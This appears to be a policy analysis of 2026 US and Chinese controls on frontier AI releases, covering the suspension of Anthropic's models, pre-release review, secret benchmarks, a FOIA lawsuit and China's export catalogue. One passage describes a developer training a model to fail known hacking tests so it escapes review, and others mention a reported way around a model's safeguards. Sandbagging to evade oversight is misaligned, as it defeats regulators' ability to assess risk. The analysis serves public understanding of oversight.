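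Developers have few protections in the process. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, and Tillipman (2026) notes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the NSA director can designate a model without a request from its developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies problems for the government too: major developers could decline to take part, 30 days could be too short to find the dangers, and federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract spies and criminals.

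OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless welcomed the order. Tillipman gives the conventional explanation that companies that took part could help write the terms, and that joining a voluntary scheme was their best argument against a compulsory one. She also thinks they wanted to protect their government business.

### What the security memorandum adds

Three days later Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which mainly concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI. It gives agencies more power over the companies that supply them, but it does not restrict publication or require anyone to submit a model for review.

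The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces rely on. Where the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This applies even to a company that only supplies another contractor. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year.

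The memorandum also requires the NSA and other security agencies to form partnerships with willing developers to protect their technology. These partnerships may include vetting staff, sharing threat intelligence and jointly attacking models to find weaknesses. A classified annex contains further instructions.

It is unclear whether a company that declined a pre-release review would violate these policies. Most of them assign duties to agencies, such as getting the newest models to security staff without delay, and none clearly requires a developer to join the review scheme. But the wording is broad enough to worry a supplier. Earlier in 2026, after a contract dispute, the government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures.

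In June, before the review scheme existed, Tillipman described how ordinary purchasing could make such a scheme compulsory in practice. An agency buying an AI service might first give a higher score to bidders whose models had gone through the government's review. Later it might accept only reviewed models. Contractors would pass the condition on to their suppliers, so a developer could face it without signing a federal contract. Her forecast is based on similar programmes. The government's security programme for cloud computing, for example, began as guidance and became a practical requirement for selling to agencies before Congress wrote it into law.

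### The directive of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm that Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

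Rozenshtein calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says those rules fit the case awkwardly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to stop Americans from using Fable too, and knew that a ban on foreigners would do so. This is an inference about motive, but a plausible one, since an official told Axios that the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

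Sacks gave the fullest public version of the government's case, although he had left his White House post. He said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the result amounted to a working cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he said, and used export controls only after it refused. The official who spoke to Axios gave a different reason, saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could end the ban by repairing the safeguards if they were the problem, but it could do little about the government's security.

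Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It had reviewed what it believed was the report behind the order, and found that the method revealed a few minor software flaws that other models on public sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic accepted that nobody could make a model's safeguards perfect, and warned that if officials held every company to the standard of withdrawing a model over such a narrow failure, nearly all new releases would stop.

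Anthropic confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, that the report came from researchers at Amazon, one of its investors. It also disclosed that Fable had in one case demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested, including several older versions of Claude, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic's argument concerned marginal risk. If its results are right, attackers could get elsewhere almost everything that withdrawing Fable denied them. Its account is more specific than the government's, but the company was testing its own product and had a strong interest in the result. Officials could also reasonably worry more about what someone might do with a better way around the safeguards than about the flaws in the report. Anthropic itself expects people to eventually find methods that unlock a wide range of a model's hacking skills.

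The government's history with Anthropic makes its motive harder to judge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government also reportedly had no plans to place export controls on other models with comparable abilities. But two weeks later, it asked OpenAI to limit a similarly capable model. The administration treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, but it was concerned about both companies' models.

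### How the controls ended

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relaxed the ban on 26 June by allowing Mythos 5 to return to a set of American organisations, which his letter called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained restricted while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

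According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, a further letter from Lutnick, seen by Reuters, set out what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them before they cause harm
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

The department could restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The mention of future models had the broadest effect, because it turned a dispute over two products into a lasting arrangement covering products not yet developed.

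Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail. It promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It said it would quickly tell the government about serious ways around the safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to show the government its threat reports before publishing them. This would let officials see some of the company's research early, though Anthropic mentioned no right to block its publication.

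The company also trained a new filter. By its own figures, the filter blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless programming requests. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the civilian testers were apparently much less concerned about the original safeguards than the officials behind the ban were.

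### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, wanted the company to start with a small group of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 24 June. He reportedly wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

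OpenAI released the model on 26 June to about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman had told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI announced that it had limited the preview at the government's request and had told officials which companies were taking part. Altman complained publicly that the process was not optimal and told staff that OpenAI did not want it to be long-term.

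The limits covered all three versions of the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described one of them, Terra, as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Based on that description, delaying Terra would have protected very little, although a model with similar general performance could still be better at hacking. OpenAI may have found it simpler to launch the three together.

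The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the limited release, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The review scheme under the executive order did not yet exist, since agencies had until August to design it. Officials had therefore used requests to help decide when a major model was released and who could use it first.

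### The August framework

The White House finished its framework by the 1 August deadline, an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials presented the final version to companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so its terms are known mainly from people who attended.

Those people told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework defines neither term. During a 30-day review before release, the developer would keep the model in a highly secure environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. Several officials would share the review, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions. Testing later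 versions makes the results more relevant to what customers will receive, but leaves less time to change a model before launch.

Many smaller developers appeared likely to fall outside the scheme. The vague definition also caused some difficulty for larger developers. One person told Axios in September that the government was in effect relying on companies to know when they were building a new frontier model. Sources also said they still did not know how to start the process or who would review a model. It was unclear which organisations could become trusted partners, or whether a foreign government could be one.

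The framework leaves out open-weight models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. The executive order had not distinguished between open-weight and other models, and officials told companies that they might include open models later, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

Open models are exempt partly because the scheme relies on cooperation before release, and Chinese companies, which make many of the best open models, have little reason to cooperate with Washington. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, said that the scheme was never going to be the right tool for a model such as Kimi K3. That does not explain why American open models are exempt too. The case for checking a model before release is stronger for open models, at least if they are as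 capable as closed ones, because nobody can recall published weights. UK AISI and Epoch AI found that open models were some months behind closed ones at hacking, which gives officials a reason to start with closed models but not to ignore open ones indefinitely.

### Voluntary scheme or licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now runs the equivalent of a licensing system. It says officials decide what standards a powerful model must meet, who may use it early and when the public gets it. The administration calls the framework voluntary, and the order expressly rejects licensing. A source told Axios that officials had intervened over GPT-5.6 because it was about as capable as Mythos, not because their approach had suddenly become stricter.

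The three measures gave the government different kinds of influence:

| | Directive to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All versions of GPT-5.6 | Advanced closed models |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release | Before release |
| Legal force | Binding order | None known | None |
| Length | 19 days for Fable 5 | 12 days from limited release to clearance | Up to 30 days of government access |

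The events of June came close to a licensing system, in which a company needs permission before it acts and faces consequences if it acts without it. By the government's own account, Anthropic refused an informal request to withdraw Fable and then received a binding order. The government also cautioned OpenAI against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval, according to a source cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*. OpenAI had good reason to think that the government might act against it if it refused.

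But fear of an order does not fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. The source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown. OpenAI had also welcomed the order at the start of June. A company may want a good relationship with a large customer and regulator without any particular threat.

The administration is right that, legally, it has created no licence. Just Security argues that the president could not have required preclearance through this order, because it invoked no statute authorizing such a requirement, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. But this protects a company only if it refuses to comply and is willing to fight in court. Anthropic disputed the June directive but still complied within hours.

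"Licensing in practice" fairly describes how the government treated Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 in June and July. The phrase has less support for the period after August, because no company is publicly known to have refused a review under the framework. If a leading developer released a covered model without a review and suffered no penalty, the administration's description would be much more believable. If the developer instead lost contracts or received another export control letter, the critics would have strong evidence.

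An informal system can also be worse for companies than a formal one. An applicant for a licence usually knows the criteria, gets a decision with reasons and can appeal. According to Mondaq's summary, investors complained to Axios that nobody knew what rules would govern the next release. Transformer accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but it similarly calls the June directive arbitrary because no formal test or agreed threshold preceded it.

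The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly name his own party's national committee a trusted partner and exclude the opposing party's before an election. This case is hypothetical, and it would fit poorly with the purpose of early access under the order, which is to support secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. But if officials ignored that purpose, a company or party left out might never learn of the decision, and the order would give it no right to sue.

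### Proposals for a law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a stronger government power shortly before the directive. In a June essay on AI policy, he argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model that presents unacceptable risks in light of a third-party assessment. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement on the directive, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

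Under a law of this kind, Amazon's report would have gone to an independent assessor, who could have tested whether Fable gave attackers anything that other models did not. Officials would have had to explain their decision to Anthropic, and a court could have reviewed it. But the assessment would have taken time, and if the danger had been as serious as Sacks claimed, the government would have needed to suspend the model in the meantime.

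The Center for American Progress supports a temporary power to restrict models. It wants Congress to require public disclosure of each restriction, let companies challenge it in court, and perhaps keep the right to override the president. These conditions would also apply to restrictions on open models and to those based on older powers such as export control. The Center considers the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act to be early attempts at the problem. Rozenshtein likewise argues that if Washington treats frontier models as security assets that it can switch on and off, Congress should set the standards and the process.

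Under Tillipman's proposal, CAISI would publish the standard that models have to meet, approved outside assessors would do much of the testing, and the NSA would supply classified details about threats in a confidential annex. The test questions would stay secret so that developers could not train their models to pass, but a company could still read the standard and challenge how officials applied it. CAISI would need more money and a firmer legal basis, which only Congress can provide.

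Anthropic's support for legislation is partly self-interested. It had just lost its newest products for almost three weeks, and would benefit if competitors faced the same rules. A large developer can also afford assessments that might burden a smaller one. This is a reason to design the thresholds carefully, but it does not weaken the argument that a power to withdraw products needs written limits.

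### Developments up to December

By December the administration had added more voluntary commitments and new bodies. In late September, leading AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditing, which Trump described as "morally binding". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. The group was due to consider standards for advanced models and whether laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its outside participants included Sacks and Condoleezza Rice. In 2001, Rice had upheld the Reagan directive on fundamental research.

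Later that month, Clayton said Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported. He also said he did not want to hold developers back. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. The Justice Department set up its own AI task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicted that the Democratic majorities elected that month would investigate the AI companies.

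On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These steps concern how companies supervise themselves and give the government no new legal power to stop a release.

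### Emergency or routine?

The Copenhagen School would first ask which audience had to accept the threat, and in May the most important one was President Trump. Bessent's side wanted him to act on the danger from models that can hack, while Sacks warned that review would let China take the lead. Both made security claims, Bessent's side for more control over releases and Sacks against it. Trump sided with Sacks at first, but 12 days later he accepted a weaker version of the order. This looks more like ordinary bargaining than a response to an emergency.

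The June directive is the best candidate for an exceptional measure. It was the first of its kind, took effect immediately and cut off every customer's access to a product with almost no explanation. But Commerce did not have to persuade Congress or the public before sending the letter, because it apparently relied on a power it already had. Anthropic obeyed the order without accepting the claim behind it. The case resembles the airport waiting zones that Basaran discusses, which also rested on ordinary law.

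CIA director John Ratcliffe made his comparison with nuclear weapons on 30 June, the day Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic, so the most dramatic language did not coincide with the harshest measure.

The Paris School better explains the August framework, which relies mainly on a classified benchmark, access logs, lists of approved partners and meetings between officials and company staff. NSPM-11 adds contract terms and vetting. None of these measures needs a public declaration of emergency, and each can outlast the officials who introduced it. The June ban and these measures also reinforced each other. The ban lasted less than three weeks, but Anthropic regained its customers by agreeing to cooperate on future models, which created a continuing procedure.

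A stricter test is whether the power to approve a publication passed to a different body. This happened for 19 days with Fable 5 and 12 days with GPT-5.6. For later closed models, the framework gives officials early access and a say in choosing the first users, but its terms leave the final decision to the developer. Open-weight developers kept full control of their releases. None of these measures required government approval to publish a research paper, so securitization, where it occurred, applied to access to a few finished models and not to AI research as a whole.

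## Who publishes safety findings once security agencies oversee testing?

The US government did not restrict research papers in 2026, but it told its own testing unit, CAISI, to stop publishing. Until June, CAISI tested models before release and was the government's main source of public information about what they could do. Its reports, such as a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with American rivals, help companies choose between models and help researchers build on the tests.

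### The halt at CAISI

Soon after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. A Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times attributes this to people familiar with the matter. Some officials took the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Others were upset with him because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the entire administration was working closely together.

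CAISI had been losing influence for two months. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that in April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In May officials had the unit take down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The section on AI threats in Trump's June security memorandum mentions security officials but not CAISI.

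The unit kept testing models. According to Transformer, it seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the government's June ban but to have had little influence on the decision. When the ban ended, Anthropic announced that CAISI had found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The public learned of this favourable government finding from the company that benefited from it, and an unfavourable finding might not have been made public.

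The halt had at least one exception, a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that CAISI and UK AISI published in July. Officials may have been more willing to publish the limits of a Chinese model than those of an American one, though one report is weak evidence for that.

The reporting on the June halt does not support the idea that it was meant to please the AI industry, though some critics worry that officials will mute CAISI's findings for that reason. OpenAI had talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. A developer that expects good results has reason to want a credible tester to confirm them.

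### From CAISI to CAISSI

Officials had tied the halt in the unit's reports to other work, chiefly the testing framework. Agencies finished the framework by 1 August, but the unit had still not resumed its reports in November. By then it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes a unit without a permanent head. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the parent institute, was also the unit's acting director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped. The White House did not respond to AP's specific questions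 about the unit.

An informal reporting line can influence findings even if nobody edits a report. A tester who finds a serious flaw in a model the White House has already cleared would have to contradict the office supervising the work. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISSI receives only $10 million a year, while estimates of UK AISI's budget range from almost six to about eight times as much.

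### What a classified threshold hides

Scientists can't check someone else's test without a good description of the tasks, scoring rules, number of attempts and computing power used. Under the executive order, agencies classify the benchmark used to decide which models count as covered frontier models, so they can keep these details from the public.

Even the number of attempts can change how a reader interprets a score. UK AISI disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview took over the institute's simulated network in three of ten attempts and that a newer version did so in six of ten. The success rate doubled, but two equally able versions would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The newer version may well be better, but these results alone are not enough to establish that.

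A classified threshold raises the same problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the NSA ran each model ten times and counted it as covered if it succeeded at least five times. A model with a true success rate of 30% would reach the threshold in about 15% of such tests. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 50, it would almost never reach it. An outsider who doesn't know the number of attempts cannot tell whether a designation reflects careful testing or chance.

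Researchers also cannot argue about where officials set the threshold. A low threshold sends fairly harmless models to review, while a high one misses dangerous models, and choosing between these errors is partly a political judgement. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order tells agencies to design the review scheme with AI developers and mentions no other group. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that smaller companies, academics and journalists cannot find out how consistently the NSA applies the threshold. Some of a developer's own engineers may not know the threshold either, if they lack security clearances.

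CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a model's review or say whether one took place. The public knows that GPT-6 Astra was reviewed because Sam Altman chose to mention it, calling the review "productive".

Outsiders can still run their own hacking tests on any model on general sale, but they have no official result to compare theirs with. They cannot run these tests on a restricted model such as Mythos 5.

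### Reasons to keep a test secret

Hickok criticises the arrangement but recognises a good reason for classifying the benchmark. An adversary who studied it could work out which attacks the government would miss.

Developers could also train their models to score well on a published test, as some open-weight developers may already do. A developer that wanted to stay below a hacking threshold and avoid a 30-day review could instead train its model to fail the known tasks while leaving the rest of its hacking skill intact. Testers would find this much harder to detect if the developer had already seen all the questions.

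The Semafor columnist gives another reason: the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on what is coming. If officials want that head start for attack and defence, publishing the results promptly would waste it. A test with this purpose is a form of intelligence gathering, so the public should not expect it to replace CAISI's reports.

These arguments are strongest for the test questions and the details of unrepaired flaws. They are weaker for the cut-off, although publishing it would help a developer who wanted to stay just below it. They hardly apply to the number of attempts, the rate of false alarms or the names of the covered models, since developers already advertise their strongest models. Examination boards face a similar problem, and they usually publish the syllabus but keep the questions secret until the exam. Tillipman similarly proposes a public standard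 with secret questions.

The order does not suspend the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, so Hickok goes too far in saying that such requests cannot reach the benchmark or its results. However, the act exempts properly classified records, and the government has used that exemption to withhold the review framework.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The Protect Democracy Project requested the August framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026), filed in the federal district court in Washington, names the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. The group believes that frontier models need rigorous testing, but that the public deserves to know how officials decide which ones to approve (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's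 secret rules for AI model release*).

In a draft order for the judge, Protect Democracy (2026) asked for all non-exempt records by 30 September. It also wanted a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the government's reason for withholding it.

The science office answered within two weeks and released 132 almost completely redacted pages. They showed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

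In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record:

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse
- the documents naming the trusted partners who get early access to models
- the records identifying the legal authority for both schemes

On 30 October the cyber director's office refused to release anything it had found. The Information reported that this came despite the agreement that the two sides had reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small news site, describes the index of 30 records, which run to 60 pages:

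| Withheld record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential government advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Confidential government advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners officials had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

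The records remain secret, but the index shows that messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, one day before OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies and five weeks before the date on the framework. This fits Altman's remark to staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. Officials were apparently approving individual customers before they had finished writing the terms for access.

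The government cites the draft executive order as its record on legal authority. The draft dates from three days after Trump cancelled the first signing, and the final order invokes no statute that would let officials require a review. Lawyers may have given other advice that the search missed or nobody wrote down. But if the draft is the only record, the legal analysis predates the framework it is supposed to support. The index also lists no participation terms for GOLD EAGLE.

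The government cites business confidentiality as well as security to justify secrecy. It says it derived the names of trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. The confidentiality claim therefore also protects developers' commercial interests, and outsiders cannot check whether officials chose the partners fairly.

The national security claim for the framework is hard to judge from outside. When the suit began, a White House spokesperson said that documents being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This suggests that some of the material was unclassified, although the spokesperson may have meant other documents. The government still concluded that it could not separate out any part of the seven pages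 for release. A judge can settle such questions by reading the records in private, but judges usually defer to officials on classification. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

### The request to keep models from UK AISI

UK AISI was still publishing, but it can test a model before release only if the developer provides access. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The request reportedly came from Cairncross's office, which had also been involved in the halt at CAISI. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Bloomberg story in Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

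A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners abroad. That is reasonable if a model can find flaws in those systems. But the request also gave American officials influence over what a British agency could measure, and therefore over what it could publish before a model's release.

It is not entirely clear which models the request covered. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* links it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Anthropic had already left UK AISI out of testing for Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States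 had access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have been following the government's request or its own policy. British officials quoted by the *Financial Times* suspected a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

The American official said the policy had been for the US government to review "every new frontier model" first. De Zoete's letter shows that this did not always exclude the British. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as saying UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI also submitted Astra to the American review, so the US government may still have reviewed it first.

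The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again give UK AISI early access without displeasing Washington. It is unclear from the report whether the institute received the models it had missed. Even a rule that only delayed British access could have taken away most of the institute's testing time, because a developer may release a model just a few weeks after finishing it.

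### What the public can still read

With CAISSI's reports halted, people outside government rely mainly on developers' system cards and on published reports from UK AISI and independent evaluators. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. Independent evaluators publish only some of their reports.

| Source | Who controls access to an unreleased model | Who can edit or withhold the findings |
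|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | The developer |
| UK AISI report | The developer, sometimes under pressure from Washington | The institute and the British government |
| Independent evaluator's report | The developer | The evaluator, within any terms it has accepted |
| CAISSI report | The developer | US officials, who have halted publication |
| NSA assessment | The developer | The NSA and other US officials |

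A system card can contain outside findings, but the developer decides how to present them. Transformer reports that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Transformer suggests that UK AISI has been better at finding them, but CAISI may have found problems that the companies did not publish. CAISI's own reports would have helped readers judge which explanation is right.

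UK AISI has no financial reason to flatter developers, but it depends on them to grant access voluntarily and has no direct regulatory powers. It is also a government body, so British ministers could presumably order it to stop publishing, much as American officials did with CAISI. Nothing reported in 2026 suggests that ministers have done so.

Amodei and Altman have both promoted independent evaluators, but their companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop working with them. An evaluator that wants to test the next model therefore has a reason to soften its report on the current one, even if the developer has no formal veto. A contract guaranteeing access for several releases, whatever the findings, would reduce this pressure.

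Published scores may also hide serious mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press about testing an agent that books flights. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, but it might have made a huge mistake along the way. An evaluator has to examine every step to notice this. Developers hold the step-by-step records of their own internal tests, so outsiders who see only a final score in a system card cannot check for such mistakes.

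Once a model is on general sale, researchers can record every step themselves and publish the results without asking the developer or a government for early access. They could do this with Fable 5 after it returned in July, but not with the restricted Mythos 5.

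## How does China decide which AI technology may leave the country?

Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so Beijing's export decisions affect what people elsewhere can download. A long delay in those decisions would also leave open models further behind closed ones. The Chinese government has encouraged open release for years, but on 16 October 2026 it proposed export licences for the weights and training methods of the country's largest models, and ordered companies to register such exports in the meantime.

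### Development and security

Chinese policy aims for both development and security. Xi Jinping declared in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and that security is a precondition of development. China's 2023 rules on generative AI commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials know the two goals can conflict but insist on pursuing both.

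An official can't tell from the formula what to do about a particular model. In a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which supporters of open release could cite. He also asked for security and controllability, and ended with a call for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and security.

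He sees several reasons for letting companies publish weights. Open models spread Chinese technology around the world and help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also suit companies with too few chips to serve many customers while training their next model. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, because the most capable models need expensive hardware and the state already monitors the platforms on which people could organise. He thinks a hacking threat to Chinese interests is more likely to prompt a ban.

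Webster infers that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 unacceptable, since Beijing could have stopped their release. This assumes that officials had assessed the models. The Commerce Ministry later told reporters, in answers reprinted by the technology site IT之家 (2026), that one purpose of the new registration duty was to learn what technology companies needed to export, which suggests that officials may not have done so.

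### The summer meetings

In June and early July, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Three anonymous people described the meetings to Reuters for The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The Commerce Ministry led the meetings, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, took part. Two of the sources said the discussion covered both closed and more open models, and that any limits might apply only to future models.

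One source said officials had also talked about making the leak or theft of private AI technology an offence under the national security law, and about restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Two sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. American secrecy about this hacking model may therefore have encouraged Chinese controls, though Beijing had other reasons too. In April, before these talks, the planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China.

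In May, Chinese legal experts discussed a system that was stricter on open models than the Commerce Ministry's October proposal. They proposed that basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, while more advanced technology would need a security review. Developers would not be allowed to publish the most sensitive models, or could offer them only inside China. The ministry said it had consulted major companies before making its own proposal, and the summer talks were probably part of that consultation.

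### What Announcement 48 proposes

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only with a licence (restricted). It has covered some AI since 2020. That year, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, Beijing added algorithms that personalise content. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates the July 2025 edition, which added methods for making lithium-ion batteries.

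In Announcement 48, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology propose 40 more entries, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries want to prohibit exports under 14 of them and restrict exports under the other 26. In *技术出口目录修订*, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six prohibited and 17 restricted entries among those on AI.

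Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the entries in English. The AI prohibitions include:

- tools that use AI to write and disguise malicious code, if they pass certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- high-performance agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks) for use in similarly sensitive places
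- large models trained on China's "core data", its most closely protected class of data

The restricted entries include the core technology of the largest models, some AI chip designs, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors. AI tools that find software flaws are also restricted if they meet specified benchmarks. Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out that such tools are dual-use, which may explain why the draft would license them instead of banning them.

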